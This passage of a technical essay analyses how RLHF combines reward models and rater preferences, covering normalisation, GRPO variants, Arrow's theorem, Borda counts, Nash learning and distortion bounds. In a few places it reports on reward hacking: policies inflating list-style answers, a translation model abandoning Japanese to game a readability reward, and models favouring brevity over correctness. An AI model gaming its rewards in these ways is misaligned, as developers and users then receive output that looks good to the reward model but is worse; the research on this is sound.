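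The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully, and writing summaries consistent with a news article. The reward models for the third task learned from labels on individual texts, so they had no free constants. For the other two, the team fixed the constants by adding a penalty to the training loss.

The table gives results for best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models, using 64 candidates for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which an even larger reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy.

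| Rule | Summaries, different pretraining | Summaries, same pretraining | Dialogue, different pretraining | Dialogue, same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Average single model | 85.3 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

Every ensemble beat the average single model, and the mean did best in every column. The cautious rules had a small advantage only on Reddit summaries with the two smaller sizes of reward model. With the smallest models and different pretraining runs, the mean minus the standard deviation won 73.1% of the time, the minimum 72.7% and the mean 72.1%. With the middle size, the mean minus the standard deviation beat the mean only when the members shared a pretraining run, with win rates of 81.6% and 81.4%. In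 reinforcement learning on the same task, with the largest models and the weakest penalty for divergence, the larger reward model gave the resulting policies average scores of 2.43 for the median, 2.40 for the mean minus the standard deviation and 2.37 for the mean. The average for a single model was 1.73. The choice of rule therefore mattered much less than using an ensemble.

The mean's lead in best-of-n sampling fits the theory, since leftover differences between constants would hurt every rule except the mean. But the mean also reduces random error by making full use of all five scores, and this alone could explain its lead.

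No rule for combining scores can correct an error that all the models share. If all five models overrate lists, even the lowest of their scores is too high. In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50%, both for the policy trained on the ensemble and for policies trained on each of three individual members.

### What the penalty fixes

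The penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues is 0.01 times the average of

(r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))².

Adding a constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so the penalty alone determines the constant. The penalty is smallest when the scores of the responses in the prompt's training pairs average zero, counting a response once for each pair it appears in. A score of 0 then means that a response is as good as the average response that raters compared on this prompt.

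This zero point depends on which pairs are in the training data. If raters 1 and 2 compared only A with B, rater 1's zero would move to 1.25, halfway between her scores for the two, and rater 2's would move to 1.85. A would then score −0.75 and 0.85, and B would score 0.75 and −0.85, so A would have the higher minimum. If they instead compared all six pairs equally often, the zeros would move to 0.7 and 1.05 (ignoring the penalty's slight effect on the gaps). A would then score −0.2 and 1.65, and B would score 1.3 and −0.05, so B would have the higher minimum.

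This convention is reasonable for an ensemble trained on one dataset. The members all learn from the same pairs, so their scores are measured from the same average response. They also learn from the same choices, so their noise units should be similar. The minimum is then the smallest improvement over that average that any member predicts. But new prompts have no training pairs to fix the constant, and the members may generalise it differently. Developers could check for this by subtracting each member's score for the same reference response from its other scores and seeing whether the selected responses change.

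For separate raters, the convention doesn't make the average response equally satisfactory to each of them, even if they compare the same pairs, and it doesn't change their units. A developer who takes the minimum of their scores must therefore assume that one unit above average is worth the same to each rater.

### Standardised scores depend on the other responses

Each rater's scores are commonly standardised over a set of responses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which removes both the zero point and the unit. GRPO does this with the scores in a group. Min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, also removes both. Sums of scores rescaled in either way therefore stay the same when the zero point and unit of each rater's interval scale change independently, even though no single rater decides the result.

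The drawback of standardising is that the comparison between A and B depends on which other responses are in the set. With A, B and C, the standardised sum is 0.99 for A and 0.95 for B. With D in place of C, it is 0.74 for A and 1.20 for B, even though the raters' scores for A and B are the same.

To see why, let d₁ and d₂ be the two raters' standard deviations. The means cancel when we compare two responses, so B's lead of 1.5 with rater 1 becomes 1.5/d₁, and A's lead of 1.7 with rater 2 becomes 1.7/d₂. A wins if d₂/d₁ is below 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13. Averaging standardised scores is therefore equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the original scores, with weights that depend on the other responses. Replacing C with D narrows the spread of rater 1's scores, because rater 1 likes D slightly more than C, and widens the spread of rater 2's, because rater 2 likes D less than C, so rater 1 gains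 influence.

Other measures of spread behave in the same way. The table includes max-mean normalisation, which divides scores by the gap between the highest score and the mean. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes this method alongside min-max scaling. Each table entry is rater 2's spread divided by rater 1's.

| Responses in the set | Standard deviation | Range | Highest score minus mean | Winner between A and B |
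|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.11 | A |
| A, B, D | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.38 | B |
| A, B, C, D | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.27 | B |

During training, the set consists of responses that the policy writes, so the raters' weights change as the policy learns, and the policy has no fixed combined score to maximise. Suppose the policy writes A 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In a large sample, the ratio of standard deviations is 2.08, and the standardised sum favours B. If the policy writes B 70% of the time instead, the ratio is 0.80, and the sum favours A.

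### Giving every rater an equal say

Economists have defended this dependence on other options. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from the argument that people's choices between two options alone can't show whose preference is stronger. That evidence has to come from how each person compares those two options with others. A rule that uses it must violate Arrow's requirement that society rank two options only by how people rank those two.

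Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken the requirement to let society's ranking depend on how strong people's preferences are. They consider preferences over lotteries, which reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between a person's utilities, and prove that only one rule satisfies their weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The rule uses min-max scaling to make each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, then adds them up.

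The result is easier to apply when the options form a natural list, such as the candidates in an election. For a chatbot, we could avoid depending on a small sample by scaling over all possible responses, but the worst of these would be gibberish. If both raters' models score gibberish at −10, their ranges are 12.0 and 12.7, and A wins. But if rater 2's model scores it at −20, her range is 22.7, and B wins. As with products of gains, we couldn't determine which score is right from any realistic amount of data.

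MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare ways of normalising in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They consider both people's utilities and moral uncertainty, where someone unsure which moral theory is right has to weigh the theories' verdicts against each other. They argue for equalising variances because they think this most plausibly gives every person or theory an "equal say". Equal variances make the typical gap between two options the same size for everyone. One extreme option affects the variance less than it affects the range, at least when there are many options.

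Standardising gives every rater's scores the same variance, whether the rater cares a great deal about every response or hardly at all. It therefore gives raters an equal say, but doesn't account for how much each has at stake.

The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with the same three philosophers, says that the search for a principled normalisation failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that people can sometimes gain by lying under any normalisation that never picks an outcome everyone likes less than another and doesn't let one person decide. With A, B and C, min-max scaling gives A a total of 1.25 and B 1.23. Rater 1 could reverse this by choosing as though A were no better than C, which would lower her scaled score for A from 0.25 to 0. B would then win by 1.23 to 1.00.

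Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises another objection to variance normalisation and some other methods. In some sequences of choices, following the method leads to a worse overall result according to every theory under consideration. The same can happen with raters if we standardise their scores separately on each prompt. Suppose one prompt has three responses, X, Y and Z, with the following scores.

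| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Standardised sum | 0.19 | 0.52 | −0.71 |

The standardised sum selects Y over X, which lowers rater 1's score by 3.0 points and raises rater 2's by only 0.4. If a second prompt has the same scores with the raters exchanged, the rule selects Y again. Each rater ends up with a total of 0.4, although selecting X both times would have given each of them 3.0. This comparison requires each rater's unit to stay the same from one prompt to the next, but it doesn't require the two raters to share a unit. Calculating one standard deviation per rater across all prompts would avoid the loss in this example.

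### Standardising rewards during training

Developers face the same problem when they train a language model on several rewards at once. The usual form of GRPO adds the rewards, then standardises the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the larger variance then dominates the total. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98.

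Their method standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results, which makes both correlations 0.71. They prove that the resulting order of responses doesn't change when each reward undergoes a separate positive affine change, whereas the order under ordinary GRPO can change.

One experiment used two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability, to train models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. After ordinary GRPO, a Llama model stopped writing Japanese, because the readability measure penalised difficult Japanese words and English text contains none. Another language model judged its translations better than the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were standardised separately. When the Llama model translated into Chinese, 14.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese before training, compared with 68.7% after ordinary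 GRPO and 5.6% after training with separately standardised rewards.

The result depends partly on a faulty readability reward, not only on scale. When the team added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, ordinary GRPO produced such output 1.2% of the time, and its win rate was 71.5%, close to the new method's 74.0%.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried calculating each reward's mean and variance once, on an older translation dataset, and keeping them fixed. This worked nearly as well and also prevented the problem, which suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than standardising within each group. Another advantage of fixed values is that the rest of the group no longer affects how two responses compare. But the team found that means and variances differ between kinds of text, which can make training with fixed values unstable.

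*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardises each reward in the same way, then standardises the sums again over the whole batch of prompts. The last step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, without changing the order of the responses to a prompt.

Their main argument is that ordinary GRPO loses information. Suppose two responses are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. If one response scores 0 on both, ordinary GRPO gives the two responses the same advantages whether the other scores 1 on one reward or on both. Standardising the rewards separately makes the advantages twice as large when the other response scores 1 on both.

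Liu and colleagues make the same claim about three responses that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, where it is false. The standardised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero, as in ordinary GRPO.

In their experiments, the method improved accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more responses short. Other teams have used it for different tasks, including turning music into computer programs in *Decomposer* (2026) and answering questions with parallel searches in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

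### Equal treatment can favour the easier reward

Removing arbitrary units doesn't determine how much each reward should count. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse training with a main reward, such as correctness, and an easier one, such as brevity. In one of their examples, a correctness-focused response is right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, while a brevity-focused response is right 10% of the time and always short. The expected sum of the rewards is 1.01 for the first and 1.10 for the second. They prove that if a rule treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one of them, training with an idealised version of GRPO leads the model to always produce brevity-focused responses.

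Standardising the rewards doesn't help in this example. Suppose the policy almost always aims for correctness. The standard deviation is then about 0.30 for brevity and 0.29 for correctness. Switching to brevity gains 0.9/0.30, or 3.0 standard deviations, on the brevity reward and loses 0.81/0.29, or about 2.8, on the correctness reward. As the policy switches, nearly every response becomes short, so brevity's standard deviation shrinks and its advantage grows.

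Li and colleagues instead give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when they added the rewards. Its responses were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar condition after finding that giving the harder reward a larger weight often fails to protect it.

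A condition of this kind needs a threshold, which is easy to set for a reward that records whether an answer is correct. For a Bradley-Terry score, the threshold would depend on the prompt-specific constant, so the developer would have to set the threshold relative to a reference response.

### When equalising scores makes rankings worse

An experiment in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to count against rescaling. The paper studies rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good response should satisfy. A judge model scores each criterion separately by the log-odds it assigns to "Yes" over "No", and the reward is the average of these scores.

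A criterion's reward gain is the judge's average score for responses that satisfy it minus the judge's average for responses that don't. For one judge, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3, so criteria with equal weights had very unequal effects. Using the correct labels to rescale each criterion, so that responses that failed it averaged 0 and responses that satisfied it averaged 1, made the rankings less accurate. On a dataset called PointRubric, the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge on a second dataset, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

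To explain this, they write the score on criterion k as

score = a_k + Δ_k · Y_k + ε_k.

Here Y_k is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, a_k is the average score for responses that fail it, Δ_k is the gain, and ε_k is the error left over. The difference between two responses' rewards then splits exactly into three terms:

- B is the difference we would see if every criterion had the average gain and there were no errors.
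- G is the effect of unequal gains.
- E is the effect of errors.

Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 2. The better response satisfies the first, and the worse one satisfies neither. On the second criterion, the judge scores the better response 2 too low and the worse one 2 too high.

| | B | G | E | Better response's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5.5 | 4.5 | −2.0 | 8.0 |
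| Equal gains | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Equalising the gains removes G, but it divides everything on the first criterion by 20 and the errors on the second, weakly judged criterion by only 2. Those errors then outweigh a clear success on the first criterion, and the ranking reverses.

Unequal gains can also cause ranking errors. If one response satisfies two criteria with gains of 2 each and another satisfies one with a gain of 20, the original scores wrongly favour the second. On PointRubric, the original scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when G was positive, but only 86.44% when it was negative.

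Part of the drop in accuracy may come from how the team rescaled the scores. When all the responses in a group satisfied a criterion, or all failed it, there was no gain to calculate, so the team left that criterion's scores unchanged. Its errors stayed on the original scale, where a typical gain is about 22, while the other criteria had gains of 1. This affected 114 of the 417 groups in PointRubric and 444 of the 565 in the second dataset. When the team first converted the scores to probabilities, whose gains are already close to 1, accuracy fell by less in every case, but it still fell, so the unchanged scores can't explain the whole drop.

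The result is consistent with the invariance argument, because these scores don't have independent, arbitrary scales. One judge answers the same kind of question about every criterion, and its log-odds have a natural zero where "Yes" and "No" are equally likely. The sizes of the scores are also evidence, because a judge that clearly separates good responses from bad ones is often more reliable. Changing each criterion's unit separately discards this evidence, so it isn't an admissible transformation here. The same reasoning supports adding two raters' log-odds when the raters judge a matter of fact.

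Fan and colleagues' method also relies on this common scale. It splits all the scores in a group into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside these two medians to the nearer one. The same limits apply to every criterion, so adding 10 to the scores on one criterion would change the results. This clipping raised accuracy on PointRubric from 75.30% to 77.22%, a difference of eight groups. Training a language model with the resulting rewards raised its score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while training on the original scores raised it to 45.8.

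We can also give reliable criteria more influence than unreliable ones without losing invariance. A standard statistical correction moves each rescaled score towards its criterion's average, and moves it further when more of the criterion's variation is error. In the two-criterion example, suppose half of all responses satisfy each criterion and the errors have a standard deviation of 2. About 96% of the variation on the first criterion is then real, but only 20% on the second. After the correction, the better response leads by about 1.18 to 0.62. Changing either criterion's unit or zero point leaves these percentages the same, so the corrected ranking, which is right in this example, doesn't change either.

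## What rankings alone can settle and what richer feedback adds

If we don't trust the sizes of the raters' score gaps, we can still use their rankings. Rater 1 ranks the four responses B, A, D, C, and rater 2 ranks them A, B, C, D. Swapping A with B and C with D turns each rater's ranking into the other's. A rule that treats the raters alike and the responses alike must therefore tie A with B, and C with D. We can conclude from the rankings only that A and B are better than C and D, which both raters already agree on.

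### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

More raters would break some ties, but Arrow's theorem limits how their rankings can be combined. When there are three or more responses, a rule must always follow one particular rater if it produces a ranking whatever rankings the raters submit, ranks one response above another whenever every rater does, and orders any two responses only by how the raters order those two.

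The running example shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the rule also treats the raters alike and the responses alike. It must then tie any two responses that the raters disagree about. Now suppose rater 1 ranks a new response E first and rater 2 ranks it last. The raters disagree about A and E and about E and C, so the rule must tie A with E and E with C. In a single ranking, A must then tie with C, but both raters prefer A to C. Arrow's proof replaces the equal-treatment assumptions with a much weaker one, that no single rater always gets her way, and still reaches a contradiction.

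The Borda count violates the last of Arrow's conditions. A response earns one point for every response that a rater ranks below it, so A and B tie at 5 points each. Suppose we add a response F that rater 1 ranks between B and A, and rater 2 ranks last. B now wins by 7 points to 6, although neither rater has changed her mind about A and B. If instead rater 2 ranks F between A and B and rater 1 ranks it last, A wins by 7 to 6. The Borda count treats the number of responses ranked between A and B as a sign of how strongly a rater prefers one to the other. This assumption is risky when a language model writes the responses, because ten near-copies of F would raise B's lead over A in rater 1's ranking from 1 point to 11.

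Majority comparison keeps the last condition but doesn't always produce a ranking. For each pair of responses, it prefers the one that more raters prefer. Voting theorists call a response that beats every other a Condorcet winner, and there may not be one. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. A third of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. No scores can represent this cycle, because X would need a higher score than itself. The paper also cites a result that, in a model of random rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three raters.

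### Lotteries over responses

Another way out is to return probabilities instead of a ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′).

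This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player wins when people prefer her policy's response. In the cycle above, the solution writes X, Y and Z each a third of the time. A policy that always wrote X would lose two times out of three to one that always wrote Z, but the mixture wins half the time against any opponent.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a reward model does. In their example, one group prefers Y to X, a second prefers X to Z, and a third prefers Z to Y. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. If the first group makes up 29.3% of the population and the others 35.3% each, the equilibrium policy produces X and Y 35.3% of the time each and Z 29.3% of the time. A policy trained on a single reward model, with no penalty for divergence, always produces X. If the first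 group becomes slightly larger than the others, the equilibrium hardly changes, but the reward-model policy switches to always producing Y.

The equilibrium mixes responses only when there is a cycle or an exact tie. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two responses, one of which is preferred by slightly more than half of the population. RLHF and NLHF then both always produce the more popular response. For example, if we average the choice rates of raters 1 and 2, A beats B 51.4% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always produces A and rater 1 never gets her favourite.

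We could instead pick a rater at random each time and return her favourite, so that A and B each appear half the time. But we would need to know what each rater ranks first, which pooled comparisons don't show. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first places are compatible with the pairwise rates, and choose a policy that reflects them. For example, everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each other response, so the share who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest win rate.

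### What a pooled reward model represents

Most developers don't explicitly use any of these rules. They pool all the raters' comparisons and train one reward model, which ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) credits this observation to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023).

The proof is short. Let p(y, z) be the share of comparisons between y and z that y won, and suppose that raters compared every pair equally often. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted wins match its actual wins:

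Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z), summing over all other responses z.

If y has a higher score than y′, the model gives y a better chance than y′ against every other opponent, and more than a 50% chance against y′ itself. The left-hand side is therefore larger for y, so y must have won more comparisons. The right-hand side is the Borda count with win rates in place of rankings, so the scores follow the Borda order.

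The proof assumes that the model can give each response its own score and that the best fit is finite. Some pairs may appear more often than others, as long as both responses in every pair come from the same distribution. The result concerns only the order of the scores, but without a penalty for divergence, that order alone determines which response the trained policy writes.

The table shows how often each of the four responses beats the others, averaged over raters 1 and 2.

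| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 51.4% | 76.1% | 74.3% | 67.3% |
| B | 48.6% | | 75.2% | 78.8% | 67.5% |
| C | 23.9% | 24.8% | | 52.4% | 33.7% |
| D | 25.7% | 21.2% | 47.6% | | 31.5% |

B has the higher average, so a pooled reward model scores B above A, though by less than 0.01. Yet A beats B head to head, and A also has the higher total when we train a separate reward model for each rater and add the scores. If the raters had compared only A with B, the pooled reward model would have put A ahead by 0.06. So pooling the comparisons can rank responses differently from adding separate scores, and its result depends on which other responses the raters saw. Munos and colleagues count it as an advantage of preference models that their prediction for A against B depends much less on the rest of the training data.

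### Majorities and unanimous preferences that pooling overrides

In the running example, the majority ranking is A, B, C, D, but the pooled reward model ranks the responses B, A, C, D. The pooled model therefore violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the majority ranking whenever one exists. The margin here is tiny, but it can be larger. If three of five raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, most raters rank A first, but B wins the Borda count by 7 to 6.

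Such a rule respects unanimity, because a response that every rater prefers to another earns more points. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward model can't score each response independently. The paper proves that fitting a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds the results, can violate both majority consistency and unanimity. This is true for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses.

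Their proof uses a construction that we can fill in with numbers. Three responses have the following features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of the raters have weights of 1 and 4, so they rank the responses a, b, c. The other third have weights of −1 and 0, so they rank them c, b, a. The best-fitting shared weights are about 0.47 and 0. We then add a slightly altered copy of each response. The copy of c has features of −0.01 and 0.005, so it scores 0.01 for every rater, above c's score of 0. With the shared weights, however, it scores about −0.005, below c. All the raters prefer the copy, but the two groups do so for different reasons, and a model with only two weights uses them to fit the much larger disagreement over a, b and c.

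Ge and colleagues argue that the linear model captures common practice, since a reward model is linear if its last layer is linear and we treat the rest of the network as fixed. But developers usually train the rest too, so the network could learn a feature that separates c from its copy. The theorem shows that unanimity isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that reward models often violate it. Ge and colleagues also design a rule for linear models that satisfies both requirements, based on Copeland's method, which counts how many other responses each response beats by majority.

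Xiao and colleagues reply that standard training often implements Copeland's method already. The violations arise when several raters label the same pair and disagree, but in practice each pair usually gets one label. Every comparison then has a recorded winner and no margin, so counting wins is the same as counting majority victories, and a Condorcet winner gets the highest score. If several raters do label a pair, developers can replace the labels with the majority's choice. In the running example, this gives A three wins, B two, C one and D none, which matches the majority ranking.

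The reply holds for the labels in the dataset but not necessarily for the preferences of the people who gave them. If people choose A over B only slightly more than half the time, a single recorded choice will favour B almost half the time. Counting wins also works only if every response is compared with every other, whereas reward-modelling datasets often compare each response with just one other. Replacing choices with a majority vote also discards the choice rates, so a 51% win rate counts as much as a 99% one.

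### Trade-offs between prompts

Rankings would be insufficient even with only one person to please. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a single developer who has preferences between whole language models. They prove that no algorithm that sees only which response won each comparison can always select the developer's favorite model.

1. Take two language models, P and Q. P gives the better answer to a cooking question and Q gives the better answer to a tax question. They are otherwise identical.
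2. One possible developer cares more about cooking and prefers P. Another cares more about tax and prefers Q.
3. Both developers prefer the same response to each question, so they produce the same comparisons.
4. The algorithm must choose the same model in both cases, so it is wrong for one of the developers.

Whitfill and Slocum also determine exactly what the developer needs to know about the scores. If her preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, two sets of scores represent the same preferences between language models only if one equals a·r + b(x), where r is the other set. The constant b(x) may differ between prompts, but the unit, set by a, must be the same for all of them. Error-free comparisons leave the scores much less determined.

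The theorem doesn't cover choices with errors. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct and the developer equally careful on every prompt, her choice rates would supply the common unit. Whitfill and Slocum answer that choice rates measure how easy a comparison is, not how much it matters. A rater will almost always reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake, and almost always reject one with dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two flaws as about equally serious. This example is persuasive because it doesn't require unusual noise. They add that a dataset with one label per pair doesn't contain choice rates anyway.

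Whitfill and Slocum ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, then fit the reward model's score gaps to these amounts by least squares. This gives the gaps a common unit across prompts, assuming that each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater. The payments concern only differences between responses, so they do not determine the constants C(x). Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and raters reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

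In their most direct test, two language models differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. The researchers compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that used the payments. The version with payments favoured the rater's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with payments favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%.

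Two larger experiments give weaker support. In one, a reward model served as the ground truth, and training on its exact score gaps raised the average score 50% more than training on its choices did. This shows that precisely known gaps are valuable, but people don't report their preferences that precisely. In the other, which used the real payments, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When the researchers weighted each case by how much raters would pay, the figures were 56.7% for the method trained on payments and 52.8% for DPO. We would expect this difference, because the first method is trained to prioritize the cases raters would pay more for. On differences of style, DPO did better, at 66.7% to 55.6%.

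Some of their other evidence depends on arbitrary units. They report that training on payments reduced the squared error in predicting held-out payments by 56% relative to DPO. But DPO's score gaps are in noise units and the payments are in money, so part of DPO's error may come from the mismatch unless they rescaled the gaps first. They also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution isn't logistic. But the model only requires the errors on a given pair to be logistic, not the gaps across different pairs.

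Payments don't put different raters on a common scale, either. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's payments by the standard deviation of that rater's payments, citing the theorem that the unit of a person's scores is arbitrary. The theorem allows rescaling one person's scores by a constant, but using a different constant for each rater changes their relative weights when the scores are combined. A dollar may also matter more to one rater than to another.

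### Trade-offs between people

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average satisfaction we lose by relying on pooled comparisons. They assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))). The sensitivity β is the same for everyone, and it is also the largest possible gap between two Bradley-Terry scores. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best policy's average utility to the average utility of the policy the method chooses. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

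If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses, even with unlimited users. The lotteries of Munos and colleagues achieve exactly this value. For a pooled reward model without a penalty for divergence, the distortion is at most the square of this value, and for large β it is at least about β.

| β | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for a pooled reward model |
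|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2.7 | 1.54 | 2.39 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose β is 5 and 2.5% of users have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every alternative. The other users have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for every alternative. The utility difference is 100 times as large for a minority user, but it moves her choice rate only from 50% to 99.3%, a shift of 49.3 points, while a majority user's rate shifts by 1.25 points. Each minority user therefore has about 39 times as much influence as a majority user, and with these numbers every pair of responses splits evenly. No method can identify a from such data, although its average utility is 0.025 and each alternative's is 0.010.

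The penalty for divergence can make a pooled reward model much worse. In another of their constructions, raters almost always compare responses x and y with a popular response z rather than with each other, and the starting policy rarely writes z. Let β be 5 again, and suppose 97.5% of users have utilities of 0.2 for x, 0 for y and 1 for z, while the rest have a utility of 1 for y and 0 for x and z. Then y beats z 3.1% of the time and x beats z 3.0% of the time, so the reward model scores y above x. The penalty keeps the trained policy from writing z often, so it ends up writing y, whose average utility is 0.025, compared with 0.195 for x. In constructions like this one, the loss grows exponentially with β. The lotteries' guarantee still holds, because they use the direct comparison between x and y, which x wins 71% of the time.

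These are worst cases, and the loss in the running example is much smaller. If we count each rater's lowest score as a utility of 0, the pooled reward model chooses B, which has a total utility of 3.0, over A, which has 3.2. The ratio is 1.07, while the worst-case limit for a range of 2.7 is 2.39.

The size of the distortion depends on where utility 0 lies. Adding 0.1 to every utility in the minority example would lower the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.1 without changing any choice. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same sensitivity, so that a unit of noise represents the same amount of utility for each user. Under that assumption, the loss comes from pooling the comparisons rather than from using comparisons at all. If each user compared every pair many times and we knew who had made each choice, we could recover each user's utilities up to a constant, add them up and find the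 best response. Without the assumption, even these data would not determine the users' relative weights.

### Grades, ties, ratings and references

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the unit or zero point of each rater's scores, so it makes sense to ask raters for more than a choice. The table lists the common kinds of richer feedback and what each can add.

| Feedback | What it can fix for one rater | What raters must have in common |
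|---|---|---|
| Grades, such as "slightly better" | The sizes of gaps, measured in grades | The meaning of each grade |
| Ties | The sizes of gaps, measured in smallest reported differences | The smallest difference they report |
| Willingness to pay | One unit for all prompts | The value of money |
| Ratings, such as 1 to 5 | One zero point for all prompts | How they use the numbers |
| Comparison with a fixed reference | A zero point on each prompt | The value of the reference, and a unit |

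*Grades.* Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) model graded preferences statistically in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Thresholds on the score gap separate the grades, and the rater chooses a grade above threshold ζ with probability σ(gap − ζ). Earlier methods set the size of each grade by hand, for example by requiring a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds together with the scores.

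Grades can distinguish two raters who make the same choices equally often. Suppose a careless rater values B above A by 1.5 and has a sensitivity of 1, while a careful one values B above A by only 0.5 and has a sensitivity of 3. Both choose B 82% of the time. If both use "significantly better" for gaps above 1, the careless rater gives B this label 62% of the time and the careful rater only 18%. The grades distinguish the raters because both use the same threshold. If the careful rater instead uses the phrase for any gap above a third, she also gives B the label 62% of the time, and the grades no longer distinguish them. Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds to all raters, so their model assumes without testing that everybody means the same thing by each grade.

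Even when a rater makes no errors, her grades can show which gaps between responses are larger, which her choices alone can't. If she calls B "significantly better" than A and A "slightly better" than D, the gap between B and A is the larger one. Such evidence moves an ordinal scale towards an interval scale, but it doesn't necessarily fix the overall unit. If every label fits the thresholds, scaling up the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, as with perfectly ordered comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore penalize large thresholds, and the size of the final scores depends on that penalty.

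They tested the method on two datasets with seven grades. On 448 held-out examples, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained by the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Results on ordinary accuracy were more mixed. On one benchmark, the new method averaged 0.843 with a Llama model, compared with 0.802 for the best older method, but an older method did better with two other language models.

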